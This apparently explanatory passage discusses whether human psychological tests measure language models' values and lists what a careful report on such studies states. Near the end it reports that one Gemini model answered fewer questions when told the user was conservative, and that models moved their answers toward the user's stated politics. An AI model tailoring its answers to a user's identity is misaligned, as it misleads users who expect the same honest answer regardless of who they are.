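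In a 2025 position paper, Tom Sühr and colleagues argued that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They pointed out that test developers calibrate human tests on people, so the scores have no established meaning for other respondents. A person's score on a sexism questionnaire is informative because studies have linked people's scores to how they judge female job applicants. Nobody has established that link for language models, and Jung and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't exist.

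Others would rather repair the tests. Items written for people let researchers compare models with the public, and many of their faults have known remedies. Balanced keying removes the effect of a general habit of agreeing on scores. That habit accounts for most of the differences between some groups of models. Paraphrases and translations show how much a result depends on particular wording. Open-ended answers are closer to how people use the models.

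All three remedies make a score more dependable, but only a comparison with behaviour can show whether the score measures the intended trait. Jung and colleagues recommend building tests around realistic tasks while keeping the psychological theory behind the human questionnaires, which is something of a compromise between the two positions.

Contreras's results count against the expectation that new items will solve the problem. The items were about language models and the statistics were excellent, but the scores failed in much the same way as those from human tests. Asking a model to describe itself may be a bigger mistake than asking it about the wrong traits.

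Whether researchers should abandon a human test also depends on what they want to learn from it. Thurstone separated the opinion a person expresses from the attitude behind it. If millions of people ask a chatbot about immigration, the opinions it expresses matter in their own right, and election survey questions are a reasonable way to sample them. The objection from Sühr and colleagues is much stronger when researchers treat the answers as signs of a hidden trait, such as prejudice or a desire for power.

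### Reporting a model's "values"

A careful report should give readers enough information to decide which of these claims the evidence supports. It should state:

- the exact version of the model, the date and the settings
- the items, the language and the translation, with separate results for each language, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues recommend
- how many versions of the prompt the researchers used, and how far the score moved between them
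- the score that a model would get by ignoring the content of the items
- whether the sample consists of runs, prompts, items or models
- how many answers are missing, and to which questions
- what behaviour the researchers compared with the answers, and how they measured it.

Missing answers can bias a result. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues supplied details about the user, one Gemini model gave a usable answer to only 59 per cent of the questions, and it failed to answer more often when the details suggested that the user was conservative. Researchers should report how answers change with what the model is told about the user. Telling models that the user was conservative instead of liberal moved their answers 0.6 to 1.5 points in the conservative direction on a five-point scale.

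For example, Mistral Large mostly chose left-wing and libertarian answers to the official Political Compass Test, in four runs each in English, Spanish and French. That description is more accurate than "Mistral has left-libertarian values", which is how a newspaper might summarise the results. The model's economic score ranged from −4.9 in English to −6.6 in Spanish, and eight of its 744 answers were missing because the service limited requests. The researchers did not test whether it gives left-wing advice.
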